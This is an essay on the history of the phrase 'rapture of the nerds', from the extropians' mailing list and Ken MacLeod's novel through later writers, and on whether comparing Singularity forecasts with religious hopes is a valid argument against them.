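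David Krieger almost certainly wrote the glossary. In August 1999 Doug Jones, another member of the list, named Dave Krieger as its author and quoted a few entries, including one that defines a child as "a larva that eventually turns into a human being". Krieger also signed his contributions to the extropians' FAQ "dV/dt", the mathematical notation for a rate of change, and those letters match the initials of the pseudonym, David Victor de Transend. The glossary was on the same website as Krieger's home page. He also wrote the FAQ's entry on uploading, which explained the idea seriously to newcomers, while his glossary compared the Singularity to the Rapture as a joke.

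We don't know exactly when Krieger wrote the entry. Sandberg's page is undated, but it links to material from 1998, so its present form cannot be older than that. Jones's post shows that the glossary existed by August 1999. Krieger had been inventing joke words for the movement long before then. A lexicon kept by More credits him with "extropiate", a name for drugs that sharpen the mind or lengthen life, in December 1991. The glossary could therefore be several years older than the novel, but nothing proves that it is.

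There is one faint sign that the joke was not yet common in 1997. That July, a member of the list who was researching a story asked for terms connected with the Singularity. Sandberg replied with about twenty, from "autoevolution" to "transcend", but left out "Techno-Rapture", which he later put at the top of his own page. He may not have seen it yet, or he may have thought the writer wanted real terms rather than jokes.

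The extropians are unlikely to have taken their joke from MacLeod. Williams was reporting "technorapture" as an established in-joke by the spring of 1999, and the first known discussion of the novel on the list came that August. In a 2005 post, Sullivan quotes MacLeod's expression and treats "Technorapture" as a separate one, his own label for the most extreme version of the Singularity, in which technology advances explosively within hours and everybody on Earth gets uploaded.

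Most likely, the extropians were joking about a technological Rapture independently of the novel, and MacLeod either heard some version of the joke or arrived at the same comparison himself. But "technorapture" doesn't mention nerds. An extropian who used the word was making fun of an idea and of himself for holding it. Adding nerds turns the joke on the kind of person who would want such a thing. MacLeod may have added that part himself, even if his later disavowal is accurate about the rest.

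### Who first made the comparison?

MacLeod was almost certainly not the first to compare the Singularity to religion in general. By December 1996, members of the extropians' mailing list, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, were already arguing under the subject line "Singularity-worship".

The comparison with the Rapture in particular is harder to date. One of the clearest early cases comes from the symposium on Vinge's essay that Robin Hanson organised in 1998. According to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson invited 34 people to comment and 13 did. Vinge then replied, and anyone could join a discussion on the extropians' list from 6 to 20 September.

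Two of the *comments on Vinge's Singularity* together contain every element of the joke. In one, the science-fiction writer David Brin placed the Singularity in a long tradition of "techno-transcendentalism", the hope of reaching a higher state of existence through knowledge and skill instead of prayer. His earlier examples included Marxism, Freudianism, eugenics, nuclear power and the enthusiasm for space colonies. He wrote that such dreams often come with contempt for contemporary society and a belief in "some kind of salvation" outside the normal culture, which is "often unkind to bright philosophers, or nerds".

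Brin was suggesting that the forecast may appeal to clever people who feel badly treated by their society because it offers them rescue from it. He went on to say that he thought a singularity highly likely himself, so he was not scoffing at the forecast. He feared that unless people quickly grew wiser, they would destroy themselves with weapons that were becoming easier to get.

Brin mentions salvation and nerds, and Damien Broderick's comment, which comes next, mentions the Rapture, but neither comment mentions both nerds and the Rapture. Broderick also quotes Sandberg's complaint that people give the Singularity "eschatological overtones" (eschatology is the study of the end of the world). Sandberg disliked this because it closes off discussion. Saying that nobody can predict anything beyond the Singularity leaves as little to talk about as saying that something is God's will. Sandberg,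 like Krieger, was an insider, and he seems to have noticed the religious resemblance without help from novelists.

All of this appeared within months of the novel, so it doesn't show that anyone had made the comparison earlier. Nor is there any sign that Brin or Broderick got it from MacLeod. More likely, the comparison was easy to make and several people made it. *Marooned in Realtime* and the *Left Behind* books could both have suggested it. It is perhaps 85% likely that somebody made the comparison before MacLeod wrote his novel, but there is no good basis for naming anyone.

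### Who made the words known?

The case that MacLeod spread the phrase is much stronger than the case that he coined it. Later writers who credit the phrase to anyone credit him. It is about 85% likely that the phrase reached the wider public mainly through people who got it from him or from his book. If Stross is right, MacLeod took a joke that was already going around and put it where other writers would find it.

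Doctorow and Stross also put "The Rapture of the Nerds" on the cover of a chapbook, issued with the magazine Argosy, some years before they gave their novel the same title. By 2012 the phrase had spread without its author's name attached. Brown, who had read most of Stross's and Doctorow's books, tried to remember where he had come across it and guessed that it was in one of Stross's.

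## How did the phrase spread between 1999 and 2012?

The phrase spread first among science-fiction readers. In 2007 it appeared in a trade column and a policy magazine, and by the middle of 2009 engineers, newspaper readers and radio listeners had come across it. Most of the dated examples are titles and passing remarks, so they are better evidence of who knew the phrase than of how many people did.

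### Science-fiction readers, 1999 to 2005

Cosma Shalizi is the first person known to have repeated the phrase in print after MacLeod. The title of his short, delighted review of *The Cassini Division*, *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*, set Ellen's creed against the posthumans' (Shalizi, 25 September 1999). In a list of the novel's "Deep Issues", he put "the Rapture for nerds" in brackets after "Singularity". He kept MacLeod's wording and wasn't mocking anyone. But a remark by one of MacLeod's characters had already become a general nickname for the Singularity, at least for readers of Shalizi's website.

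The phrase did not catch on at once, even among its targets. Neither Hanson nor Sullivan mentioned it when the extropians discussed the novel in October 2000.

By 3 November 2005 Sullivan was telling a science-fiction newsgroup that people "sometimes quoted" MacLeod for it. In that post, Sullivan described "something of a Singularity backlash". His example was James Nicoll, who had asked the group for optimistic stories set in space in the near future, with no great catastrophes and no Singularity. Sullivan complained that the word had become slippery, and went through the things Nicoll might be tired of, from the most extreme to the most sensible:

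- The "Technorapture", in which everyone on Earth gets uploaded within hours. Sullivan thought it perfectly reasonable not to want this, because it relies on molecular machines of doubtful feasibility working at extreme speed on everybody.
- Settings in which people can copy almost anything, including minds, and need not die. Doubts about the machinery are fair here too, but he suspected that the complainers would be just as unhappy if a writer reached the same results another way.
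- Vinge's feedback loop, in which smarter minds make themselves smarter still. He noted that smarter minds are probably also more complex, so they may need all their extra intelligence just to make another improvement of the same size.
- The problem the editor John Campbell raised when he rejected a story by Vinge about a human with enhanced intelligence: "You can't tell this story, and neither can anyone else." Sullivan replied that people who could never have predicted a posthuman world might still be able to understand it.
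- Modest improvements to human intelligence, for instance by choosing among embryos for preferred genes. He thought this could well be possible within a decade, and that scepticism must "run aground" here, because genes build the brain and intelligence seems to vary largely with them.

Only the first of these looks much like the Rapture. Choosing embryos involves no sudden ascent and doesn't let the people choosing them escape death. Someone who dismisses the whole list as a rapture for nerds is using an objection to the first item against the rest. Sullivan pointed out only that the nerds in MacLeod's book turn out to be right, and did not make this argument about the phrase.

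Two other examples from 2005 involve Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*. In a passage that the blogger lethargic_man quotes, a character called Boris dismisses the Singularity as "Christian mystic rapture recycled for atheist nerds". He is arguing with Pierre, who thinks it happened in 1969, when one computer sent another the first data packets over the network that became the internet. Both are uploaded minds travelling on a starship the size of a drinks can. Stross, like MacLeod, gave the jibe to a character in a future where much of what is being mocked has come true.

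The other example is a blogger's review from August 2005, The Stone City's *Accelerando*. The blogger thought Ray Kurzweil wrote so badly that any reader without a love of technology would feel "contempt for geeks, and their Rapture too". He used the joke without explaining it, so he presumably expected his readers to know it. He also warned that Kurzweil was tempting readers into "Disproof by Fallacy", which seems to mean rejecting a claim because someone has argued for it badly.

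### A column and a policy magazine, July 2007

Cory Doctorow (2007) used the phrase in an argument about two views of history in his Locus column, *The Progressive Apocalypse and Other Futurismic Delights*. In the first, which he called Lapsarianism after the fall from Eden, each generation is worse than the last until things cannot get any worse and the world ends. In the second, each generation builds on the work of the one before. This progress must also end, if only because people run out of improvements to imagine, and science fiction calls that end point the Singularity. Doctorow thought "the rapture of the nerds" was an apt description of this apocalypse for believers in progress.

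He considered both pictures illusions. Drawing on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, he argued that when people imagine the future, they fill in the parts they can't work out with the present. He therefore used the phrase to describe a kind of story people tell themselves, and he didn't disparage nerds, who made up much of his readership.

Doctorow's column makes the comparison between the Singularity and the Rapture look closer than it is, because it describes Vinge's Singularity as the stage at which people can upload their minds. An upload leaves the body behind and escapes death, as a raptured believer does, so anyone who finds the joke apt has a reason to define the Singularity by uploading. Vinge's 1993 essay was about greater-than-human intelligence, and uploading is not among the four routes to it that he listed. A reader named David Harmon made a similar objection under the column.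 As he remembered it, the original idea was only that some advances would change society too much for anyone living beforehand to predict the result.

Damien Broderick, who followed these arguments closely, also commented in the summer of 2007. He complained that Doctorow was repeating MacLeod's jab "yet again" and said it had been amusing "the first couple of times".

That same month the phrase appeared in *The American Interest*, a magazine about politics and foreign affairs. *Humanity 2.0* (2007) was mostly an essay on *Accelerando*, written for readers who might never have heard of the Singularity. One of its headings is "The Rapture for Nerds", the wording in MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division*. A few lines below, the reviewer wrote that MacLeod had "tagged" the Singularity in that novel with the "humorous yet telling moniker" of "the rapture of the nerds", a wording the novel doesn't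 contain.

The essay and the column came out too close together for either writer to have got the new wording from the other. "Of the nerds" must already have been in use, and Doctorow and Stross's chapbook for Argosy had probably helped spread it.

Both writers also attributed to MacLeod himself the view that the Singularity is religion for clever people. He may well think so, given that he reportedly doesn't believe in AI. But the novel is poor evidence for it, because the character who sneers at the Singularity belongs to a society with its own scripture and martyred prophet.

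### Engineers, newspapers and radio, 2008 and 2009

In June 2008 IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of a professional association of electrical engineers, published a special report on the Singularity. In the opening essay, *Waiting for the Rapture*, Zorpette (2008) wrote that many believers expect to avoid illness and death by moving their minds from one mechanical body or virtual paradise to another. He said this was why people had also called the Singularity "the rapture of the geeks". He did not mention MacLeod or any other source for the name.

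Zorpette used the phrase to accuse believers of wishful thinking about death, and he was much harsher than Doctorow. In IEEE Spectrum he asked why a mere journalist should question Kurzweil's conclusion that some people now alive will live indefinitely, and answered, "Because we all know it's wrong." He then gave some reasons, including the believers' careless extrapolation and weak grasp of neuroscience, but his initial answer was not an argument. He still agreed with much of what the believers said. He called the brain "a very powerful and very odd computer" and thought machines would eventually become conscious. He also acknowledged that some versions of the Singularity "dispense with the life-everlasting stuff". He objected to the promise, which the phrase describes well, that uploading would come in time to save people alive today.

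The rest of the issue was less hostile than its opening. Zorpette had looked for contributors who, with a few exceptions, had not publicly taken a side, and he gave Vinge the last word. Robin Hanson, who had once worried about MacLeod's portrait of the extropians, contributed an article on the economics of a Singularity. On 3 June the report reached Slashdot, a news site popular with programmers. In *IEEE Special Report On the Singularity*, posted there, jbcarr83 (2008) judged that most of the articles took the view that the Singularity will happen. The article he recommended was Richard Jones's sceptical piece on molecular machines, "Rupturing the Nanotech Rapture", so at least two articles in the issue had the Rapture in their titles.

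Stross used the phrase the same month, in the interview that Canavan quoted, but he was complaining about other writers. He thought they had piled "extra cruft" onto Vinge's idea until the Singularity became a placeholder for what MacLeod had called the rapture of the nerds. Used this way, the phrase criticises lazy plots, so someone could agree with Stross and still take Vinge's essay seriously.

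That September, Crown published *Rapture for the Geeks: When AI Outsmarts IQ*, by the law professor Richard Dooling. The non-fiction book covers the history of computers, the dangers of earlier technologies such as nuclear weapons, and what may follow once computers are more intelligent than people. Dooling found that prospect alarming, so a name invented to make the Singularity sound silly now appeared on the cover of a warning about it. Christians had also noticed the phrase. During the 2012 discussion with Doctorow and colleagues, Rick Brown posted a link to a 2008 page called "The Rapture of the Nerds" on the website Think Christian.

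The New York Times article that Brown quoted in the same message was almost certainly John Markoff's "The Coming Superbrain", from May 2009. In the passage Brown quoted, Markoff credited MacLeod with the phrase without naming the novel, then mentioned a remark by Kevin Kelly of Wired about the dates that utopians choose. The article probably brought the phrase to its largest audience up to that point. It also made the attribution easy to check and repeat, as Brown did three years later.

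On 28 May 2009, a technology commentator explained the phrase on Radio New Zealand National. In his speaking notes, it.gen.nz's *The Rapture of the Nerds* (2009), he assumed that listeners knew nothing about the Singularity or the Rapture and defined both. He also played clips of HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He said that MacLeod had "coined" the phrase, "I think to lampoon the rather breathless enthusiasm for uploading into a machine". He may have read Markoff's article a few days earlier, but "coined" is a stronger claim than Markoff's "described".

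The commentator laughed at believers in the Singularity and found the whole idea rather "self-satisfied and smug", but he didn't claim they were wrong. When the interviewer in his script asked whether he thought it wouldn't happen, he answered, "I really don't know", and added that there were at least as many grounds for concern as for adoration.

Some AI researchers were making the comparison by then. Commonweal, a Catholic magazine, quoted Eric Horvitz of Microsoft as saying that "technologists are replacing religion" and that their ideas resonated in some ways with the Rapture. He thought this had begun in the previous five to eight years. He did not use MacLeod's phrase and may not have had it in mind.

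### Two words are enough

On 4 January 2010, members of MetaFilter, a community discussion site, were arguing about hopes of this kind in a thread titled *The constant undertone of the singing formed the theme that bound her*. One member, clockzero, wrote that it is natural to hope for a better world, but that anyone who expects to enter it by transcendence is "in religious territory". A minute later someone recommended MacLeod's Fall Revolution novels. Then another member, wuwei, posted only the words "nerd rapture". Nine people marked that comment as a favourite, compared with two for clockzero's. The numbers are tiny, but wuwei could evidently count on being understood, and the joke had become a way to dismiss the idea without giving a reason.

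Believers were tired of the joke by 2011. That October, Singularity Utopia objected to an article called "William Gibson's Geek Rapture and Other Technological Musings", and claimed to meet such hostility often from people who were supposed to like technology. The joke was by then associated with Gibson, the novelist who wrote *Neuromancer*, as well as with MacLeod.

### The novel of 2012

After Doctorow and Stross's novel *The Rapture of the Nerds* came out in September 2012, people no longer had to know the joke to come across the phrase. Kirkus Reviews, writing for booksellers and librarians, explained the Singularity as "the technological Rapture". The reviewer also read the title as describing nerds' rapture at seeing two of their favourite writers collaborate. By late November, The Daily Omnivore had an entry defining the phrase as "a derisive term for the technological singularity".

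The authors were less derisive than their title suggests. When they discussed the novel with readers online in September, soon after it came out, the writer R. U. Sirius said he had expected something more savage. Stross replied that the first part, a novella called "Jury Service", had begun as a playful exercise, not a critique of singularitarians. Because it was set after the Singularity, he also found it hard to savage today's dreamers "from a setting where their dreams have already come true". MacLeod had the same difficulty, though he may not have wanted to savage them at all.

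Doctorow described the book's attitude as "a kind of measured ambivalence, rather than raw contempt", and told readers that parts of the Singularity story excited him as much as they excited its keenest promoters. Stross said that if the Rapture of the Nerds happened tomorrow and everyone uploaded to "AI heaven", it would be "kind of cool". "I'm a skeptic, not a hater," he wrote, adding that he wouldn't call himself an optimist either.

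Stross and Doctorow had both changed their minds over the years. Stross wrote *Accelerando* between 1998 and 2004 and worked on the later novel from 2003 to 2011, and he said that anyone who read them in that order would see his view of the Singularity evolve. In between, he had come to the "uneasy realization" that extropian and singularitarian thinking had the same structure as millenarian Christianity, which expects an imminent and total transformation of the world. Doctorow told the group that he was still enthusiastic about transcendence through technology, but that he now recognised something religious in it and wondered how he had missed it. The novel was his way of being funny about something he took seriously. He told another reader that he did not find the Singularity useful as a forecast. He thought it was best understood as a metaphor for people's anxiety about the speed of technological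 change.

According to the abstract of an academic article, *There and Back Again*, Stross's *Accelerando* and Doctorow's *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom* make uploading and technological immortality seem normal and so encourage people to believe in them. This could be true even though the two writers later gave a novel a mocking title. Stross himself said he had treated the ideas less critically in *Accelerando*. The writers' obvious enjoyment of the idea also helps explain why the phrase was so popular with these readers.

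### New wording and new owners

The people who kept "for nerds" were mostly thinking of the novel. Shalizi was reviewing it, Sullivan knew it well, and the SF Encyclopedia, a reference work, still quotes "the Rapture for nerds" and attributes it to "a character" in the book. The writers who credited MacLeod without mentioning the novel wrote "of the nerds". The change slightly alters the joke, because "for nerds" makes the Rapture sound like a substitute product for customers who can't use the original, while "of the nerds" makes it an event that happens to them.

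Credit for the phrase passed from a character to MacLeod himself, and some later writers, like Zorpette, credited no one. After 2012, the credit could also go to the wrong book. *We need a new word for the historical singularity* (2023), a blog post, derives the phrase from the title of Doctorow and Stross's novel, which came out fourteen years after MacLeod's. The mistake is easy to make because a search for the exact words "the rapture of the nerds" turns up their novel, while MacLeod's has a different title and slightly different wording inside. Stross never claimed the phrase, and had told readers in 2012 that even MacLeod got it from somewhere else.

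The blogger mainly complained that the meaning of "Singularity" had changed. By 2000, he wrote, there were two useful ideas: technological change that feeds on itself until even the near future is unpredictable, and the arrival of superhuman intelligence. Then the word came to mean people living pleasantly inside computer simulations, which he thought was the opposite of unpredictability, and this "Rapture" sense "effectively" took over. This is one person's impression, but Harmon had made much the same complaint to Doctorow sixteen years earlier. The joke probably helped narrow the word's meaning, though Kurzweil's promises of immortality must have done more.

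### Why not "technorapture"?

The extropians' own one-word joke, in print by 1999, made the same comparison but stayed mostly among people who already knew the subject. None of the writers who chose "rapture of the nerds" instead explained why, so the reasons that follow are inferences.

The most likely reason "rapture of the nerds" spread more widely than "technorapture" is that it mentions people. "Technorapture" describes an event, and readers have to know something about that event to see why the word is funny. Nerds are a familiar type of person, and one that readers wouldn't expect to see in religious ecstasy. The variants support this explanation, since "rapture of the geeks", "Rapture for the Geeks", "geek rapture" and "nerd rapture" all keep a word for the people.

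"Rapture of the nerds" also suited a wider range of speakers than "technorapture" did. Extropians used "technorapture" about themselves, so an outsider who borrowed it would have sounded like an extropian. Nerds and outsiders could both joke about nerds, so the phrase suited Doctorow, who half shared the hope, as well as Zorpette, who thought it had "gone on too long". Sullivan used both expressions in his 2005 post. He defined "Technorapture" and placed it on a scale, as if it were a technical term, but quoted MacLeod's line as a joke.

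MacLeod's name probably helped the phrase spread at first, because a columnist can quote a novelist more easily than an in-joke from a mailing list, and the phrase appeared in the extropians' comic dictionary under only a pseudonym. But his name can't have mattered for long, since Zorpette used the phrase in 2008 without attributing it to anyone, and wuwei did the same in 2010.

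## Does resemblance to a religious hope count against a forecast?

Someone who answers a forecast with the words "nerd rapture", as wuwei did on MetaFilter, leaves readers to supply the argument. It goes roughly like this:

1. The Singularity has the shape of a religious hope. It promises an end to death, soon, for people like the ones who believe in it.
2. People find hopes of that shape attractive and will hold them on poor evidence, or on none.
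3. So the fact that people believe in the Singularity is only weak evidence that it will happen.

First Things came close to stating this argument in 2011, when it listed likenesses between the Rapture and the Singularity and asked whether "the same impetuses" lay behind both. The first step is fair for versions of the Singularity that include uploading, but less so for the others. The long history of missed dates for Christ's return supports the second, and the third follows from the first two. But anyone who uses the phrase as a put-down presumably wants to conclude that the Singularity won't happen, which doesn't follow from these three steps.

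Suppose a woman who knows little about computers gives the Singularity a 20% chance, and then hears that several eminent engineers expect it. If she thinks they are four times as likely to expect it if it is coming as if it isn't, she should raise her estimate to 50%. Then a friend persuades her that the engineers would be almost as likely to expect it if it weren't coming, because they are afraid of dying. If the ratio drops from 4 to 1.1, her estimate should fall to about 22%, roughly where it was before she had heard of the engineers. If she had also looked into the price of computing herself, she would have no reason to discard what she learned.

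### The genetic fallacy

People who take the fourth step commit the genetic fallacy, which means judging a claim false because of how people came to believe it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. A colleague who knew only about the daydream would have had no good reason to believe him, but benzene is a ring, as Kathleen Lonsdale's X-ray work confirmed in 1929.

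Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of preparing for the Singularity, discussed the fallacy in a 2008 blog post, *The Genetic Fallacy*. He argued that a belief may have gained other support since it began, and that this support is what counts. Calling this a fallacy had seemed strange to him at first, because the causes of a belief have a lot to do with how reliable it is. He also thought that people change their minds less often than they suppose, so someone who learns that a belief came from a bad source should reconsider it from scratch. Believers in the Singularity therefore can't dismiss the joke just by naming the fallacy, because the joke gives them a reason to check their work.

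A commenter who signed as "Utilitarian" took up this question on Amor Mundi, the blog of Dale Carrico, a critic of transhumanism who taught at Berkeley. The commenter granted that singularitarians and religious believers share some basic motives, but wrote that "analysis of substance seems unavoidable." People who take homeopathic remedies and people who take antibiotics also share a motive, since they all want to get well, but only the antibiotics work.

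Another commenter replied that no "truly impartial analysis" was happening inside the movement, "because of the cultism". This is a good objection, and it goes beyond the three steps. A group that badly wants a conclusion will collect the graphs that favour it and lose interest in the rest, so outsiders should discount its arguments as well as its enthusiasm. The remedy is for outsiders to examine the evidence themselves, but the commenter was unenthusiastic about that too, suspecting that "the really smart people simply have better things to do".

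"Utilitarian" had already applied some of the discount. The commenter thought that certain AI entrepreneurs had been visibly wrong about dates for years and that transhumanists gave too little weight to mainstream scepticism. "Utilitarian" therefore used more cautious estimates than most of them, with wide margins of error, which is about as much as anyone following the three steps could be expected to do.

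### What scholars of religion conclude

The most detailed case for the first step comes from Robert Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*. Geraci, a scholar of religion, uses the term "Apocalyptic AI" for the ideas that Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil spread through their popular science books. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, break these ideas into four parts:

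- The world divides into mind and body, or software and hardware.
- People feel alienated in it, because brains learn slowly and bodies die.
- A glorious new world of computation will put this right.
- Human beings will enter that world by uploading their minds.

Ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses tell a similar story, in which good people suffer in a world that evil has corrupted until God replaces it with a pure kingdom and gives them glorified bodies to live there. Geraci and Robinson also find the same order of events in Moravec and Kurzweil, where technology makes a paradise on Earth before machines supersede biological life, much as Christ's thousand-year reign comes before the end.

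Some of the parallels are startling. Moravec and Kurzweil both expect future minds to bring back the dead by simulating them so accurately that the copies are as good as the originals. Kurzweil has called his work a "spiritual quest". Geraci also claims a causal link, saying that beliefs about uploading and transcendent machines are "the result of" Jewish and Christian ideas that pervade Western culture.

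To support this he compares the West with Japan. When factories there first installed industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them and workers brought flowers. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature, but denied that anyone can be sure a robot will ever be conscious. So engineers working with similar machines in another religious culture did not conclude that they should move their minds into them. This is decent evidence that religion shaped what Westerners hoped to get from robots, but not about how clever robots will become, since Mori and Moravec could have agreed about that and still wanted different things.

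Geraci, the scholar who has done most to establish the resemblance, does not use it to reject the forecast. He says his concern holds "regardless of whether those theologies make accurate predictions", and adds that many experts find the promises plausible. He wants the public to notice the religious content of these books because the books influence which research gets money and how people imagine living with robots. He also credits the writers with "intellectual honesty" for being open about their spiritual claims.

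Nor does Ronald Cole-Turner, the theologian who compared Kurzweil with Hal Lindsey. He points out that the first Christians expected the dead to rise within a few decades of Christ's resurrection, and that as the generations passed, their successors kept the faith and revised the details. Lindsey's followers have had to make a similar adjustment. Cole-Turner thinks it remains to be seen whether the Singularity will arrive or its believers will revise their vision in the same way. Observers can at least watch the predicted date, which ought to move later as it approaches if faith alone is keeping the forecast alive.

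James Hughes concedes more than most of his fellow transhumanists, saying that transhumanism has had millenarian strands from the start. He complains that most Singularitarians angrily reject the comparison with millenarianism, though Kurzweil had the humour to print a picture of himself as a street prophet announcing the end. But Hughes doesn't think religious ancestry discredits an idea, because many other ideas share it. He follows historians who trace the Enlightenment idea of progress partly to Christian hopes for a new world.

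His own examples show that a forecast's religious origins are a poor guide to whether it will come true. In 1626 Francis Bacon imagined a college of scientists working to cure diseases and prolong life. In the following century Condorcet and Benjamin Franklin expected people eventually to conquer disease and death through reason. Since then doctors have wiped out smallpox and average life expectancy has more than doubled, though everyone still dies. A reader in 1800 who rejected these forecasts because they sounded like the Book of Revelation would have been right about death but would have badly underestimated medical progress.

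A critic could argue from the track record instead of from motives. Nearly every prophecy of imminent salvation has failed, so the woman with the 20% estimate should have started much lower. This is the strongest use of the resemblance, and it does count against the forecast itself. How much depends on what else the forecast resembles. Moravec's estimate of when computers would match the brain's raw power also resembles engineers' projections of the cost of computing, which have a much better record. The bad record of prophecy counts most against the parts of the Singularity that have no such engineering record.

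### Carrico's three divine attributes

Dale Carrico argues that the hope would make no sense even if the engineering went well. Amor Mundi's *A Superlative Schema* (2007) begins with an old theological problem. Believers describe God as all-knowing, all-powerful and perfectly good, but theologians have never comfortably reconciled the three. Carrico thinks transhumanists want the same three things and have made them sound possible by renaming them. Omniscience becomes superintelligence, omnipotence becomes "supercapacitation" (mostly meaning a very long life), and perfect goodness becomes "superabundance" (plenty for everyone). He calls this way of talking "superlative". In his view, each new term gets its emotional pull from God and its practical meaning from something ordinary, such as science, health care or public investment.

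Carrico (2013), in *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains*, describes how people start with practical questions about medical research and who can afford treatment, and end up discussing enhancement and immortality. Similarly, he says, addressing poverty requires people with different interests to bargain, but the discussion turns to a promise that nanotechnology will make bargaining unnecessary.

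This is an accurate description of some believers. Dan Clemmensen, an enthusiast whom Damien Broderick quoted at length, predicted what amounts to omniscience: soon after the Singularity, "everything that can be known, will be known". Other believers had already dropped such absolute claims. A reader of Carrico's post quoted an old message to the extropians' list in which Broderick scolded someone for defining immortality in a "crypto-religious manner". Broderick argued that anything made of parts can come apart, so a conscious being that cannot die is a contradiction in terms. Kurzweil said that the Singularity would not bring infinite computation or memory, though he added that it might look infinite to us.

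Carrico's argument is weak against these more modest claims. A machine can be better than people at mathematics without knowing everything, just as a person can live to 150 without being immortal. The puzzles about omniscience come from the claim to know everything, so they don't apply to superintelligence. Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, argued roughly this in *Non-Superlative Religious Ideologies* (2009). He agreed that superlatives are nonsensical and do practical harm, but denied that transhumanism needs them. Michael Anissimov, quoted in Amor Mundi's *achievement of superlative futurology* (2009), instead said he openly embraced all three goals and asked how to achieve them. Carrico answered that they weren't the sort of thing anyone could achieve.

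In Amor Mundi (2009), Carrico says the "proper questions" are about what makes these goals so desirable and so plausible to people who are invested in them. Those are good questions for a student of rhetoric, but they are the proper ones only if someone has already settled whether the goals are plausible. C. S. Lewis, whose *The Abolition of Man* Carrico cites with some sympathy, made fun of this habit of explaining why a man is wrong before showing that he is wrong. In an essay of the 1940s, he called it Bulverism, after an imaginary Ezekiel Bulver.

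One of Carrico's commenters pointed out that leaving the question open creates a practical problem. If today's five-year-olds have a real chance of living for a thousand years and today's fifty-year-olds don't, that is a reason to spend more on saving the children. Anyone who sets health budgets therefore relies on some forecast, even if it is only that little will change. Carrico said he wasn't against foresight, but wanted it to start from present problems and the variety of people affected.

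In 2013 Carrico did make an argument about machines. He wrote that AI's champions had always been wrong when they said it would arrive soon, had a crude idea of what intelligence is, and relied on Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He thought more transistors were no more likely to "spit out a superintelligent AI any time soon" than a growing pile of sand or abacuses. This argument could be tested, unlike the theology, which adds nothing to it.

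### Horgan's evidence and his verdict

The science journalist John Horgan also made an argument that had nothing to do with religion in *The consciousness conundrum* (2008), an essay for IEEE Spectrum's special issue on the Singularity. He later revised the essay for Scientific American as *The Singularity and the Neural Code*.

Horgan begins with the singularitarians' estimate of the brain's computing power. A brain has about a quadrillion synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. If each handles ten electrical pulses a second, and one pulse equals one computer operation, the brain performs ten quadrillion operations a second. Some supercomputers had already passed that figure by the time of the revised version. Horgan objects that nobody knows whether a pulse is equivalent to an operation. Neuroscientists have not found the "neural code", the rules by which pulses become perceptions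 and memories. In the simplest candidate, only the rate of firing matters, so 010101 and 100011 mean the same thing because each has three pulses. If timing matters too, they mean different things and the brain handles far more information. Other candidates involve large groups of cells firing together, or single cells that respond to one famous face. Christof Koch, who worked on several of these, told Horgan it was hard to rule any of them out.

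Horgan then borrows a thought experiment from the neurobiologist Steven Rose, who imagined a "cerebroscope" that could record everything happening in a brain. If it recorded Rose watching a red bus come down the street, it still couldn't reveal what he felt, because his reaction depends on his whole history, including the bus that nearly ran him over as a child. Horgan concludes that a mind is too complex to extract and move to another medium.

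The argument about the code is strong. Copying a brain requires knowing which of its details matter, and if hormones and genes do some of the processing, as Rose suspects, there may be a great many of them. The red bus example is less convincing. Rose's childhood scare affects him now only through the traces it left in his body, so a complete enough copy would include them. An observer would need his life story to interpret the recording, but could make it without interpreting it, just as people can copy a book in a language they can't read.

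Horgan calls the Singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision" only after all this, and he quotes MacLeod correctly on "the rapture for nerds". The verdict adds nothing to his case. If the code is as hard as he says, uploading is far off, but its admirers' feelings about death have no bearing on whether he is right. He admits to sharing those feelings. At 62, with a bad knee and a poor memory, he says part of him "wants very much to believe". He doesn't believe despite that wish, so the second step of the joke's argument describes a temptation that people can resist.

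Horgan's objections also apply mainly to uploading. Engineers who want to build a machine that thinks don't have to find out how brains do it, just as aircraft designers didn't have to copy feathers. According to IEEE Spectrum, Horgan's fellow contributors Koch, Giulio Tononi and the roboticist Rodney Brooks were all confident that a machine would one day be conscious, but much less hopeful about uploading, especially within the lifetimes of people then alive.

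Horgan was harsher in a 2009 essay, calling the movement "an apocalyptic cult masquerading as science". The science writer Carl Zimmer thought the essay "devastating" but still went to a gathering of believers. He wrote in Scientific American that while mingling with people wearing S-shaped lapel pins, he felt tempted to reject the whole lot.

### Vinge, Broderick and the curve

Broderick thought Vernor Vinge had answered the joke before anyone made it. In an irritable 2007 comment on Doctorow's column, he quoted a line about the Singularity from Vinge's 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime*. According to the line, it was "an ironic accident of the calendar" that religious interest in transcendental events coincided with objective evidence of a coming singularity. Broderick said the line came from page 67, in Vinge's afterword. But his own book about the Singularity cites the afterword at page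 270, and page 67 sounds like the middle of the story. If a character says the line, Broderick attributed a character's opinion to Vinge, as so many people had done with MacLeod.

The line is half of the reply believers need. It rightly separates the religious excitement from the evidence, but it includes no support for its claim that the evidence exists. *Excerpts from The Spike* (Broderick, 2001) quotes a bolder passage by Vinge, which seems to be from the afterword. He told his readers that, provided there was no general war, "it's you" who would understand the Singularity, by living through it. Lindsey had promised his readers much the same about the Rapture. Vinge set the novel's Singularity after 2210 because the plot needed civilisation to last that long, and he apologised for the "snail's pace".

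Broderick replied that the Singularity "is not the Parousia", meaning the return of Christ. He said that some of the dead might revive if their heads had been frozen, and that the living might enter a remarkable new kingdom, but that "nobody expects Jesus Christ to be there". He called the Singularity a metaphor drawn from "the screaming upward curve of an exponential graph", and said that everything else was "guesswork and projection", mixed with hope and dread. He was therefore defending only the curve, since the frozen heads and the new kingdom must be part of the guesswork.

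He also had doubts about the curve. In *The Spike* he calls extending a trend into the future "nothing but guesswork and faith", and notes that an exponential is just the next curve people try when a straight line doesn't fit. He rates ideas for "bogosity", a measure of wishful thinking and spin, and gives evolution 0 and creation science 10. He gives the rise of science towards a Singularity a provisional 5, which is more doubt than a believer would express about the Second Coming.

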